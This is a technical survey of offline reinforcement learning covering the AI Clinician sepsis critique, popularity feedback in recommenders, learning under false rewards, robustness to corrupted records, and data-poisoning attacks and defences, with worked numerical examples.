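The most prominent system comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), in which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and grouped doses into 25 combinations. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. On records from 128 other hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave.

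In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions of the model that the original researchers had built. They attributed this to the evaluation, which used importance sampling and so gave most weight to patients whose doctors had acted as the new policy would. Doctors almost always gave drugs to the sickest patients, so those patients hardly affect the score of a policy that withholds drugs from them.

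The hospital example reproduces both of the AI Clinician's main results with a harmful policy. Importance sampling estimates the value of never treating at 0.85, well above the clinicians' 0.7425. Patients whose doctors' decisions matched the policy also survive more often than other patients, at 85% against 63.5%. Testing on data from other hospitals wouldn't reveal the error if doctors there also treat sicker patients more. Neither result is therefore good evidence that the AI Clinician's advice was safe, although the example doesn't show that it was harmful.

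Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system, using 5,366 patients who had all received both kinds of drug. Their version again scored much better than the doctors, yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They did not have the original code, used one-hour blocks and studied a sicker group, so this result is better evidence of how such a method can fail than of how the original policy behaves. They chose shorter blocks because blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours. A four-hour summary may then show a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor, because averaging has hidden the drop that prompted the drug.

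Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) did not use statistical evaluation, partly because a policy of never treating critical patients could score very well. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that better-informed clinicians may achieve better outcomes than a policy with a higher estimated value, because the model, like the clone in the hospital example, wrongly treats clinicians' choices as random within each state.

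An imitation penalty can reduce a separate weakness. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), an earlier critique suggested that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. In this group, the usual treatments have low recorded rewards, while a few rare ones have high but unreliable estimates. Staying close to the doctors' choices guards against the rare treatments, but it can't restore the information whose absence made the usual ones look bad.

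Some later systems stay closer to clinical practice. *Smart Imitator*, which learns from imperfect clinical decisions, produced sepsis policies that follow doctors' general pattern at each level of severity but use more vasopressor. The paper says clinical trials support this increase. The trials are stronger evidence than agreement between systems, since systems trained on similar records can share the same bias. But Liao and colleagues warn that a policy trained by imitation may copy the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients who move to comfort care, and recommend withdrawal for someone who could recover.

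Recent work on other treatments still uses agreement with doctors to evaluate policies. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths, and gave both a memory of the patient's history to make up for incomplete observations. Doctors' agreement with the pain-only policy correlated with slightly higher mortality (0.119), and agreement with the joint policy with lower mortality (−0.316). The first result is a warning about narrow rewards. The second is harder to interpret, because a policy of never treating would also show a favourable correlation in the hospital example.

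### Recommendations that become the next log

On a recommendation service, the log depends on what earlier policies showed. Popular items have more records than unpopular ones, so a cautious learner prefers them. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) describes how recommenders amplify this imbalance by over-recommending popular items, which makes later data even more uneven. Researchers call this rich-get-richer pattern the Matthew effect.

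Suppose users like two categories equally, but 80% of the log comes from the first. Pessimism lowers the second category's score by 0.1 because it has fewer records. With a KL penalty of strength τ = 0.2, the first category's share rises to 87%. If the service then retrains on each new policy's log, with that policy as the reference, the share reaches 92% after the second round and 95% after the third. Repeating the penalised update moves the policy towards the best logged action when the values are exact, as shown earlier, but here it compounds a small error. The shift would be larger still if the calculation included the further fall in the second category's score as its records became scarcer.

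*Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the first step of this process on two sets of video logs, KuaiRec and KuaiRand. The measure was the share of recommendations that came from the dominant categories, the most popular ones that together cover 80% of the items in the training log. On KuaiRec, a stronger penalty on uncertain items raised both this share and the reward per recommendation.

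The table compares five methods. MBPO trains a policy on a learned model of the users, MOPO adds a penalty for uncertainty, and DORL is the researchers' remedy. Total reward is the sum of the rewards in a session with a simulated user.

| Method | KuaiRec: dominant share | KuaiRec: total reward | KuaiRand: dominant share | KuaiRand: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 66.7% | 2.1 | 99.8% | 0.9 |
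| CQL | 38.6% | 2.5 | 77.8% | 2.0 |
| MBPO | 36.2% | 12.0 | 30.6% | 10.9 |
| MOPO | 47.9% | 11.4 | 34.3% | 10.9 |
| DORL | 37.9% | 20.5 | 29.6% | 11.9 |

MBPO and MOPO give the cleanest comparison because they use the same user model. On KuaiRec, MOPO's penalty raised the average reward per recommendation from 0.77 to 0.89 but shortened sessions from 15.6 recommendations to 12.8, so the total reward stayed about the same. BCQ and CQL earned far lower totals, but Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to sparse data, so these results provide little evidence about the Matthew effect.

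DORL keeps the uncertainty penalty and adds a bonus for reaching states in which past recommenders showed a wide range of items. The bonus greatly lengthened sessions on KuaiRec and helped a little on KuaiRand. DORL's dominant share on KuaiRec was slightly higher than MBPO's, so showing fewer popular categories can't alone explain the improvement there. The researchers tuned every method in the simulated environments.

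The simulated users left when recommendations repeated a category too soon, so the harm from repetition was partly built into the test. Gao and colleagues justified this rule with real logs from a video service and a music service. Among users with similar activity, those who saw more repetition were less likely to return the next day. This pattern suggests that repetition drives users away, but a hidden confounder such as boredom could also explain it. A bored user might keep replaying familiar songs and then leave.

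None of these experiments retrained a policy on its own recommendations, so they don't measure how quickly the effect grows over successive logs. *HyCoRec* (2026) observes that most remedies for the Matthew effect were studied in static settings that ignore this feedback. A related imbalance can arise within a single training run. *FairDiff* (2026) found that, in several recommenders that don't use reinforcement learning, accuracy on rarely seen items fell during training while accuracy on popular items rose.

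Showing some items at random interrupts the feedback, because unpopular items then keep appearing in the log. The KuaiRand dataset contains nearly 1.2 million such recommendations, inserted into the normal streams of about 27,000 users. Random choices also remove hidden confounding, because they don't depend on unrecorded reasons. A video service can make a few recommendations this way, but a hospital can assign treatments at random only within a clinical trial.

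## Wrong rewards, corrupted records and tampering

A log can contain false entries as well as leave out the reasons for decisions. False rewards can do surprisingly little harm. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in D4RL's logs of running robots and found that some offline methods still learned good behaviour, occasionally better than with the true rewards.

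The experiments used three kinds of false reward: zero for every record, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. One of the methods tested was ATAC, whose critic uses the least favourable values that fit the log. On Hopper's medium log, ATAC scored 84.8 with the true rewards and 91.5 with the reversed ones, while cloning scored 53.3. Hopper's true reward is higher when the robot stays upright and moves forward, so the reversed reward encourages falling over. Yet the policy trained on the reversed reward kept the robot up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the log.

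### Why a pessimistic learner reaches the goal

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid that contains a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. Recording stopped when the agent touched the lava or time ran out. An agent that reached the key could stay there forever, so the log covers its whole future. The researchers trained a pessimistic learner, which treats anything the log doesn't cover as the worst case, including whatever follows the end of a recording. It learned the same policy with each false reward, and that policy went to the key. A cloned policy failed because it also copied moves that led elsewhere.

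A rough calculation shows why the rewards matter so little. Suppose the learner counts every unrecorded step as −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. One agent touches the key after 10 steps, another touches the lava after 10 steps, and a third wanders until recording stops after 20 steps. The table gives the value of each route, with each random reward set to its average of 0.5.

| Route | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
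|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the key and stays | 0.6 | 0.0 | 10.0 | −0.6 |
| Wanders to the time limit | −7.2 | −7.2 | −0.8 | −7.2 |
| Touches the lava | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.1 | −10.8 |

The key comes first and the lava last in every column, because the missing future outweighs the reward. Li and colleagues call the incentive to stay within the recorded data the survival instinct. They show that a sufficiently pessimistic learner in effect maximises the reward it receives while never leaving the states and actions in the log. The log has a positive data bias if every policy that does well on this constrained problem also earns a high true return. Their theorem says that such a learner can find a nearly optimal policy if either the rewards are correct or the log has a positive data bias, so with that bias it can learn even from false rewards.

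A log from an optimal policy has this bias automatically because it contains no actions that depart from the policy. But if an expert occasionally takes very bad actions, the log contains them, and a learner trained on false rewards may choose them. Cloning would still work well because it would copy those actions only rarely.

Survival, meaning staying in states the log covers, requires looking ahead. A behaviour-cloned policy picks actions that are common in the log, but these may lead to states where recording stopped. An imitation penalty has the same limitation unless the critic's targets also include it.

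### Where the effect appears and where it fails

The table shows how ATAC performed on six D4RL logs.

| Log | Average of the log | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
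| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls. In Hopper's medium log, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that keeps the robot upright for long also moves it forward well. The medium-replay log mixes many behaviours and contains more ways to keep the robot upright, so the true reward matters much more there.

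HalfCheetah can't fall, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so episode length doesn't indicate quality. A learner trained on false rewards therefore does about as well as cloning on the medium log. It does worse than cloning on the medium-expert log, because it can follow the slower half of the data and still stay within the data.

Before training on false rewards, the researchers removed the records of falls from the Hopper and Walker2d logs, because a learner could otherwise have treated lying on the ground as a safe, fully recorded future. This removal affects some of the comparisons. On Hopper's random log, it raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for most of the apparent advantage of zero rewards. On Walker2d's medium log, it cut CQL's score with the true rewards from 81.4 to 2.1, so CQL's score of 2.0 with zero rewards is not evidence that it is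 extremely sensitive to rewards.

The true reward also influenced the results through tuning. Li and colleagues chose the strength of pessimism separately for each log and each false reward by running the policies in the simulator and comparing their true scores. They tried no more than four settings each time, but a user with no simulator and no correct rewards couldn't choose this way.

Goal-reaching tasks can have a similar bias. For 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles objects, the researchers recorded 10 episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from a noisy version of it. On inserting a peg, cloning succeeded in 58% of attempts, ATAC with the true reward in 82% and ATAC with the reversed reward in 92%. On pushing an object, the figures were 19%, 48% and 27%. ATAC did worse than cloning at opening a drawer, succeeding in 72% of attempts with the true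 reward and 35% with zero rewards, compared with 88% for cloning. IQL was more sensitive to the rewards than ATAC on the peg task, where reversing them cut its success rate from 60% to 11%.

The researchers had changed Meta-World so that success ended an episode and left no unknown future, while failures timed out after 500 steps. In the original version, every episode lasts 500 steps, and they note that its data generally has no positive bias. The effect therefore depends both on how people record and label the ends of episodes and on how the operators behave.

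### When the selection of episodes works against the user

Li and colleagues warn that the same mechanism can enforce a harmful bias. If the episodes that stay longest within the log are the ones the user wants to avoid, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. They add that offline learning can reproduce racial, gender and other social biases in its data, and that relabelling the rewards won't easily remove them.

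Hospital records could easily have such a bias. Suppose recording stops when a patient recovers and goes home but continues while a patient is ill. If nobody marks recovery as a successful end, the learner treats what follows as the worst case. With the numbers from the grid example, recovery after ten steps is worth 0.6 − 11.4 = −10.8, and remaining ill in hospital for 20 steps is worth −7.2. The learner therefore ranks the longer stay higher, even though the reward of +1 for recovery is correct. The reward would have to exceed about 7 to reverse that ranking. Marking recovery as a final state with no further losses fixes the problem.

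To measure the bias in a log, Li and colleagues propose training on the three false rewards and calculating

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − lowest J, 0)

J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the lowest J is the worst true return among the three resulting policies. With D4RL scores and J* = 100, the measure for ATAC is 11.8 on Hopper's medium log, 1.9 on its medium-replay log and 1.7 on HalfCheetah's medium log. It is infinite on Hopper's expert log, where all three policies score above 100.

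The result depends on the algorithm as well as the log. On Hopper's medium log, CQL scored 36.9 with random rewards, which would give an estimate of only 1.6. The calculation also needs the policies' true returns, so it is better suited to simulators than to hospitals. It is most useful for checking benchmarks. If a method scores 92 with random rewards, a score of 85 with the true rewards is poor evidence that it learned from the true rewards.

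The researchers also used the survival instinct to keep policies safe. They deleted every unsafe step from 16 logs of simulated vehicles and robots, then trained ATAC on the rest without telling it about safety. Its average level of safety violations stayed within the limit in nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did so in seven. But deleting unsafe steps helps only if the learner can find a way to stay within the remaining data. In all four tasks that involved circling, ATAC's average level of violations was about three to six times the limit.

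### How an error in each part of a record spreads

Real errors usually affect only some records. A false reward changes only the critic's target, r + γV(s′), so it affects weighted cloning only through the weights. A false next state also changes only the target, but it can do much more damage because V(s′) estimates the discounted sum of all later rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, reversing a reward's sign changes the target by at most 2, while a false next state can change it by up to 99.

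A false action in the log misdirects the imitation penalty and makes the critic credit the outcome to an action that was never taken. With a squared-error penalty, random errors in the logged actions tend to cancel out because only the average logged action matters, but errors that all point the same way don't. A false state similarly affects both the penalty and the critic, because it attaches the action and its outcome to a situation in which they never occurred.

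Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, using the medium-replay logs of D4RL's three running robots. They corrupted 30% of the records by adding random noise to one part of each, then ran the learned policies in a clean simulator. EDAC and MSG train many critics and give low values to actions on which the critics disagree. RIQL is the researchers' own robust version of IQL. The table shows each method's average score over the three robots.

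| Method | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 |

Cloning lost only 0.4% of its clean performance on average, but that performance was already low. EDAC lost 68.5%, MSG 61.5%, CQL 42.3% and IQL 31.2%. EDAC's results varied widely around its average, since it did best of all with noisy actions and almost completely failed with noisy states or next states. Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's relative robustness mainly to learning its policy by weighted cloning of logged actions. In these tests, staying close to the logged actions protected the policy from a damaged critic.

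The protection is weaker against noise chosen to do as much harm as possible, which the researchers tested in a second experiment. Cloning's average score with corrupted actions fell to 11.6, less than half its score with random noise. IQL's average over all four types of corruption fell from 43.6 to 33.1, and RIQL's from 60.0 to 56.2. RIQL wasn't always the best choice, since it scored 50.8 on Hopper with harmful noise in the states, while CQL scored 78.0.

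The harmful reward corruption reversed the sign of the reward in 30% of the records, which allows a rough comparison with the earlier results for HalfCheetah's medium-replay log. In Li and colleagues' experiments, IQL scored 43.7 with true rewards and 18.1 with all of them reversed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it scored 42.6 with 30% reversed. IQL can therefore perform almost as well when a sizeable minority of rewards are false, even on a log whose episode lengths do not indicate quality.

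### How robust IQL works

False next states produce a few extreme targets, which strongly influence a critic trained on squared error. Suppose nine records of an action have a target of 10 and a corrupted one has a target of −90. The value that minimises the squared error is the average of all ten targets, 0. RIQL instead uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the loss becomes linear at an error of 1, the value that minimises it is about 9.9.

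RIQL also combines its critics' estimates differently. Standard IQL trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which helps with most kinds of corruption because the critics' estimates tend to differ more on corrupted records. But when next states are false, repeatedly taking the lower estimate can drive the values down without limit. RIQL trains more critics and uses a low quantile of their estimates, which is less extreme than the minimum. It also rescales the states so that no single measurement dominates. When Yang and colleagues corrupted all four parts at once and removed RIQL's changes one by one, removing the Huber loss reduced performance the most.

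They also prove a bound on what IQL loses through corruption. Apart from ordinary learning errors, the loss is at most

[2·R_max/(1 − γ)²] · √(M·ζ/N)

R_max is the largest reward, M measures coverage and ζ is the total corruption across all N records. The term vanishes as the log grows if ζ grows more slowly than N. The paper calls that a mild assumption, but it fails whenever a fixed share of the records is corrupt, as in the paper's own experiments. With γ = 0.99, M = 1 and ζ/N = 0.01, the bound is 2,000·R_max, although no return can exceed 100·R_max. The proof also assumes that the critic's values are already correct, but false next states do their damage by distorting those values. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for IQL's robustness than the theorem is.

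Corrupted data can weaken a policy even when the critic is robust. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, found that corruption makes the learned policy give small probabilities to many poor actions, and that this was worse in RIQL than in IQL. It does little harm in the usual tests, where the robot always takes the most likely action. But if the robot then practises by sampling from its policy, it wastes attempts on poor actions. Making rare actions with negative advantages even less likely during practice improved performance by about 13.6% over a version without that change.

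### What more data cannot repair

Suppose an adversary may replace a fraction ε of the records with anything at all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case every learner loses at least a constant times

d · H · ε

H is the number of steps in an episode, and d is the number of features that describe states and actions. In a small problem without special features, d is the number of state-action pairs. The bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and the learner chooses which states and actions to record.

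The proof relies on concentrating the false records on the state-action pairs with the fewest records. Suppose 100 state-action pairs each make up 1% of the log. Changing 0.1% of the whole log can alter a tenth of the records for one pair and raise its average reward by 0.1. If a rival pair's recorded average is 0.05 below that raised average, the learner has no way to determine from the log whether the first pair is really better by 0.05 or worse by 0.05. Whichever pair it chooses, it could lose 0.05 per step, or 1 out of a maximum return of 20 over a 20-step episode. With 1% of the log corrupted, the same argument gives a loss of 10.

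A larger log doesn't help, because the share of false records stays the same. Robustly estimating a single average is easier, because the estimator can limit the error to an amount that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. An offline learner has to estimate many quantities, and the adversary needs to spoil only one of them.

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches this limit, using regression methods designed to tolerate false records. If the log covers everything, the algorithm needs no pessimism. If the log covers only a good policy, the learner must subtract a margin wide enough for the possible corruption, so it needs to know ε or an upper bound on it. They prove that no learner can adapt to an unknown ε in this case. A hospital would therefore need an outside estimate of its error rate, for example from checking a sample of charts by hand.

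*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) measures the total size of the errors, ζ, and allows more flexible critics. The loss from corruption grows in proportion to ζ/n, where n is the number of records, and the paper proves that no method can do fundamentally better in linear problems. The loss from a temporary sensor fault therefore shrinks as good records accumulate, but more data does not remove the loss from a fault that keeps spoiling 1% of records.

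These guarantees say little when the features outnumber the records, as they often do with images. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, although the learner doesn't know which. For a log that covers one good policy, their bound on the loss from corruption is proportional to

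H³ · √(s·κ·ε)

where κ measures how well the log covers that policy. The earlier bound has d in place of s. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller.

The usual method of subtracting a margin from every action's value fails here because, when the relevant features are unknown, the margin has to cover uncertainty in all of them. Tran and colleagues avoid this with an actor-critic method that evaluates whole policies pessimistically. However, the estimator that gives the best bound is too slow for large problems, and the squared error of their fast alternative grows with √ε instead of ε, where ε is the corrupted fraction of the log. When 1% of the log is corrupt, √ε is 0.1, ten times ε. Even without corruption, the bound shrinks only as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

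### Deliberate tampering

Developers often train on logs that other people have shared, so a malicious contributor or data processor could alter records. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who does this to make the trained policy earn as little reward as possible. The attacker can change a small part of the log, needs no expert knowledge of the task and can train a rough substitute for the victim's policy.

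Their attack reduces coverage by targeting rare sequences of decisions. One per cent of a log can contain all of its evidence about how to recover from a stumble, for example. Changing 1% of the data by about 5% in magnitude cut performance by 90% in some of their tests, and the changes evaded existing detection methods. An attacker who could see only 1% of the data still achieved 86% of the effect. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, random noise in 30% of the records reduced IQL's performance by only about a third. The methods and tasks differ, but the contrast fits Zhang and colleagues' proof that a small number of false records does the most harm where the log has little data.

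Zhou and colleagues also argue that poor coverage of sequences makes errors grow exponentially. If the target policy visits a state-action pair up to C times as often as the log does, they bound the mismatch over l steps by C^l, or 1,024 when C = 2 and l = 10. The actual mismatch may be smaller, however, and guarantees for pessimistic learners worsen only with the square root of the single-step mismatch C*. The measured damage is a stronger reason than this bound to take the attack seriously.

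The share of altered records therefore does not reliably indicate the danger. If 10,000 of a million records were altered, a random check of 1% would probably include some of them, but the inspector might not recognise them, because changes of 5% may look like ordinary sensor noise.

One defence is a certificate, which guarantees that a limited amount of tampering can't change the result. Li and colleagues mention COPA, a certification method that covers the addition or removal of up to K episodes. A simple way to get such a guarantee is to split the log into separate parts, train a policy on each and let the policies vote on every action. If 50 policies vote 35 to 15 for braking, an attacker has to alter at least ten parts to produce a tie. The certificate covers only the stability of the decision, which may have been poor even without tampering. Each policy also learns from only a fiftieth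 of the data, which hurts most in the rare situations that attackers prefer to target.

### Using a small trusted set

Another defence starts from a few episodes that somebody has checked. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier to distinguish trusted episodes from those in the main log. If d is the classifier's estimated probability that an episode comes from the trusted set, the episode's weight in cloning is

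w = d/(1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2

This ratio measures how much more common an episode is in clean data than in the log, provided the classifier is perfect and the two sources supply equal numbers of examples. If 40% of the log is corrupt, a clean episode gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, while a recognisably corrupt one gets 0.001. The method requires no information about how the corruption happened. It differs from weighting by return, which false rewards can distort.

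The theory separates the errors due to limited data, an imperfect classifier and the limits on the weights. The upper limit causes no error if it is at least 1/(1 − α), where α is the corrupt share of the log. A limit of 2 is therefore high enough only if no more than 50% of the log is corrupt.

Pandian and Baheri tested corrupted rewards, states, transitions and actions on four simulated robots. Weighted cloning kept over 80% of its clean performance with up to 60% of episodes corrupted. By their fitted line, ordinary cloning would keep about 52% at that level. BCQ and BRAC were less predictable, and BRAC failed on Walker2d when state noise affected 40% of episodes. When state noise was light and there was little to remove, weighted cloning did 3% to 7% worse than the best alternative on two of the robots.

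The results for complete corruption are harder to accept as evidence for the method. When every episode's actions were corrupted, weighted cloning achieved a return of more than 10,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. The theory doesn't cover this case because the log contains no clean episodes to favour, and reweighting can't restore the original actions. A return of 10,000 is above 80 on D4RL's scale, about twice what cloning usually achieves on the clean medium log. Something other than the removal of corrupt episodes must have contributed, perhaps expert episodes in the training data.

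The trusted set was 20% of the expert episodes, which is generous. The comparison didn't include a policy cloned from those episodes alone, so it doesn't show how much the rest of the log added. With a much smaller trusted set, cloning it alone would be less reliable, but the classifier would also have fewer examples to learn from. The classifier might then reject unfamiliar but useful behaviour along with the corrupt records, so a trusted set needs to include the rare situations that matter, such as a robot recovering from a stumble.

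## Filtering and reweighting the log

A learner can use a trusted set to decide which episodes to prefer, but somebody has to check the episodes in that set first. If the recorded rewards are reliable, the learner can instead rank episodes by return and train more often on the best ones. The imitation penalty then pulls the policy towards the behaviour of the better operators, without any new data.

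Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, show that this is equivalent to training on a log from a different behaviour policy. Suppose episode i has weight w_i, the weights add up to 1, and J_i is the expected return of the policy that produced the episode. The reweighted log then matches one in which somebody picks policy i with probability w_i before each episode and follows it to the end. That behaviour policy has an expected return of

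Σ w_i · J_i

If nine clumsy operators and one skilled operator each contribute the same amount of data, nine-tenths of the log comes from clumsy operators. Giving the skilled operator's episodes nine times the weight raises their share of the weighted data to half.

### Choosing the weights

Percentile cloning keeps only the episodes with the highest returns, such as the top 10%, and trains a policy to imitate them. The same filter can precede any other offline method.

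Return weighting keeps every episode but gives better ones more weight:

w_i = exp(G_i/α) / Σ exp(G_j/α)

G_i is the episode's return, rescaled so that the worst episode in the log has 0 and the best has 1. These weights maximise the weighted average return plus α times the entropy of the weights. The entropy term prevents all the weight from going to the best episode. The formula has the same form as the KL solution, with episodes in place of actions and α in place of τ. The best episode has 148 times the weight of the worst at α = 0.2, and about 22,000 times at α = 0.1.

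Advantage weighting replaces G_i with G_i − V(s₀), where V(s₀) is the average return that the log's operators achieve from the same starting state. Suppose they average 0.8 when the mug starts near the arm and 0.3 when it starts far away. A near episode with a return of 0.8 has an advantage of 0, and a far episode with a return of 0.6 has an advantage of 0.3. Return weighting would favour the near episode, although its operator only matched the average for that starting state.

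The next table applies return weighting to ten equally long episodes from the same starting state. Seven have a return of 0, two have 0.5 and one has 1. The effective sample size, 1/Σw_i², is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give an equally precise average.

| Weighting | Weight of the best episode | Implied behaviour policy's return | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 0.20 | 10.0 |
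| α = 1 | 21% | 0.34 | 8.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 37% | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| α = 0.2 | 83% | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| α = 0.1 | 99% | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Top 30% only | 33% | 0.67 | 3.0 |

A lower α raises the implied return but reduces the effective sample size. At α = 0.2, the effective sample size of this log is little more than one episode. For a log of 1,000 episodes in the same proportions, it would be about 145, so a large log can support a much lower α than a small one.

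Reweighting can change the learned policy a lot even if the penalty strength stays the same. In the earlier mug example, the operators used the handle, the best grip, 5% of the time, and a policy with τ = 4 used it 9.4% of the time. Treating each grip as an episode and weighting it with α = 0.2 raises the handle's share of the log to 79% and the policy's use of it to 87%. If the critic's values were exact, lowering τ to about 0.52 instead would give the same policy. But a lower τ gives more influence to the critic's errors, whereas the weights depend only on recorded returns.

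Reweighting doesn't solve the averaging problem of squared error. *SelfBC* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows that weighted cloning with squared error copies the average action of the reweighted behaviour policy. If drivers who pass an obstacle on the left earn the same return as drivers who pass it on the right, taking the average action still leads to a crash.

### Which logs leave room for improvement

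Weighting can't help if all the episodes are equally good. Hong and colleagues measure the opportunity by the return positive-sided variance, which counts only episodes that beat the log's average:

V₊ = average of [max(G − average G, 0)]²

Suppose a share p of the episodes comes from an expert who always earns 1, and the rest earn 0. The average return is p. Each expert episode exceeds it by 1 − p, and the others contribute nothing, so

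V₊ = p(1 − p)²

V₊ is largest, at 0.148, when p = 1/3, where its derivative, (1 − p)(1 − 3p), is zero. It is 0.081 with 10% expert episodes, 0.125 with 50%, and 0 when the log is purely expert or purely poor. V₊ is small when expert episodes are rare because few episodes beat the average, and small when they are common because the average is already close to the best return.

The measure is highest when one-third of the episodes are expert, but other logs can allow a larger gain. Perfect weighting could raise the average return by 0.67 in a log with one-third expert episodes and by 0.99 in a log with 1%. The measure is lower for the second log because so few of its episodes are worth copying.

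### Results on 62 logs

Hong and colleagues tested cloning, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on 62 logs. They made 32 of these, for four simulated robots, by mixing random data with 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% medium or expert data. The other 30 were ordinary D4RL logs. They averaged each result over five training runs. The table gives Hopper scores on the D4RL scale.

| Log | Learner | Equal weights | Top 10% | Return weighting | Advantage weighting |
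|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% expert, 90% random | Cloning | 5 | 6 | 105 | 103 |
| | CQL | 14 | 37 | 103 | 108 |
| | IQL | 18 | 36 | 101 | 100 |
| | TD3+BC | 65 | 64 | 105 | 102 |
| Medium | Cloning | 52 | 58 | 54 | 56 |
| | CQL | 74 | 71 | 73 | 71 |
| | IQL | 55 | 65 | 57 | 57 |
| | TD3+BC | 56 | 64 | 62 | 62 |

On the mixed log, every learner reached expert level once the weights favoured good episodes. The log already contained enough good behaviour, but the imitation target had kept the learners from using it. Weighting made little difference on the medium log, where the episodes are more alike.

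The other logs followed a similar pattern. The probability that a randomly chosen training run did better with weighting than with equal sampling was above 70% on mixed logs and about 50% on ordinary ones. Among logs with similar average returns, weighting helped more when the positive-sided variance was higher. Weighting by return and weighting by advantage gave similar results, probably because these robots always start in nearly the same position.

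The top-10% filter failed on the mixed Hopper log because far fewer than 10% of the episodes are expert. Expert data makes up 10% of the records, but a random Hopper policy falls almost at once, so its episodes are very short and far outnumber the expert ones. The paper's positive-sided variance for this log is 0.0029, which by the formula implies that about 0.3% of the episodes are expert. A top-10% filter would therefore keep about 30 random episodes for every expert one. On HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, the filter raised cloning's score from 2 to 77. A fixed percentage works only if it roughly matches the share of good episodes, which the user may not know.

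The evidence for the AntMaze tasks is much weaker. In Hong and colleagues' main results, weighting raised IQL's success rate on one medium maze from 3% to over 40%. But Yue, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decoupled Prioritized Resampling for Offline RL* that ordinary IQL performed far below its originally published level in these results. In their own comparison, ordinary IQL reached the goal in 70.5% of attempts on that maze, against 61.3% with advantage weighting and 8.3% with return weighting. The doubt mainly concerns the mazes, because Hong and colleagues also reran their experiments with IQL's official code and reported similar overall gains.

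### When a high return is luck

The argument for weighting assumes that an episode's return measures how good its policy was. This is true when the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. In a random environment, a bad decision can also lead to a high return by luck.

Hong and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. One always yields a reward of 0.6, while the other yields 1 or 0 with equal probability, averaging 0.5. If the learner keeps only episodes with returns above 0.8, every remaining episode is one in which the second action yielded 1. The filtered log has an average return of 1, but a policy that copies it averages 0.5.

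Return weighting makes the same mistake more gradually. Suppose the log holds 50 sure payments, 25 winning flips and 25 losing ones.

| Weighting | Share of the gamble | Average return in the weighted log | True return of the copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| α = 0.5 | 56% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| α = 0.2 | 79% | 0.91 | 0.52 |
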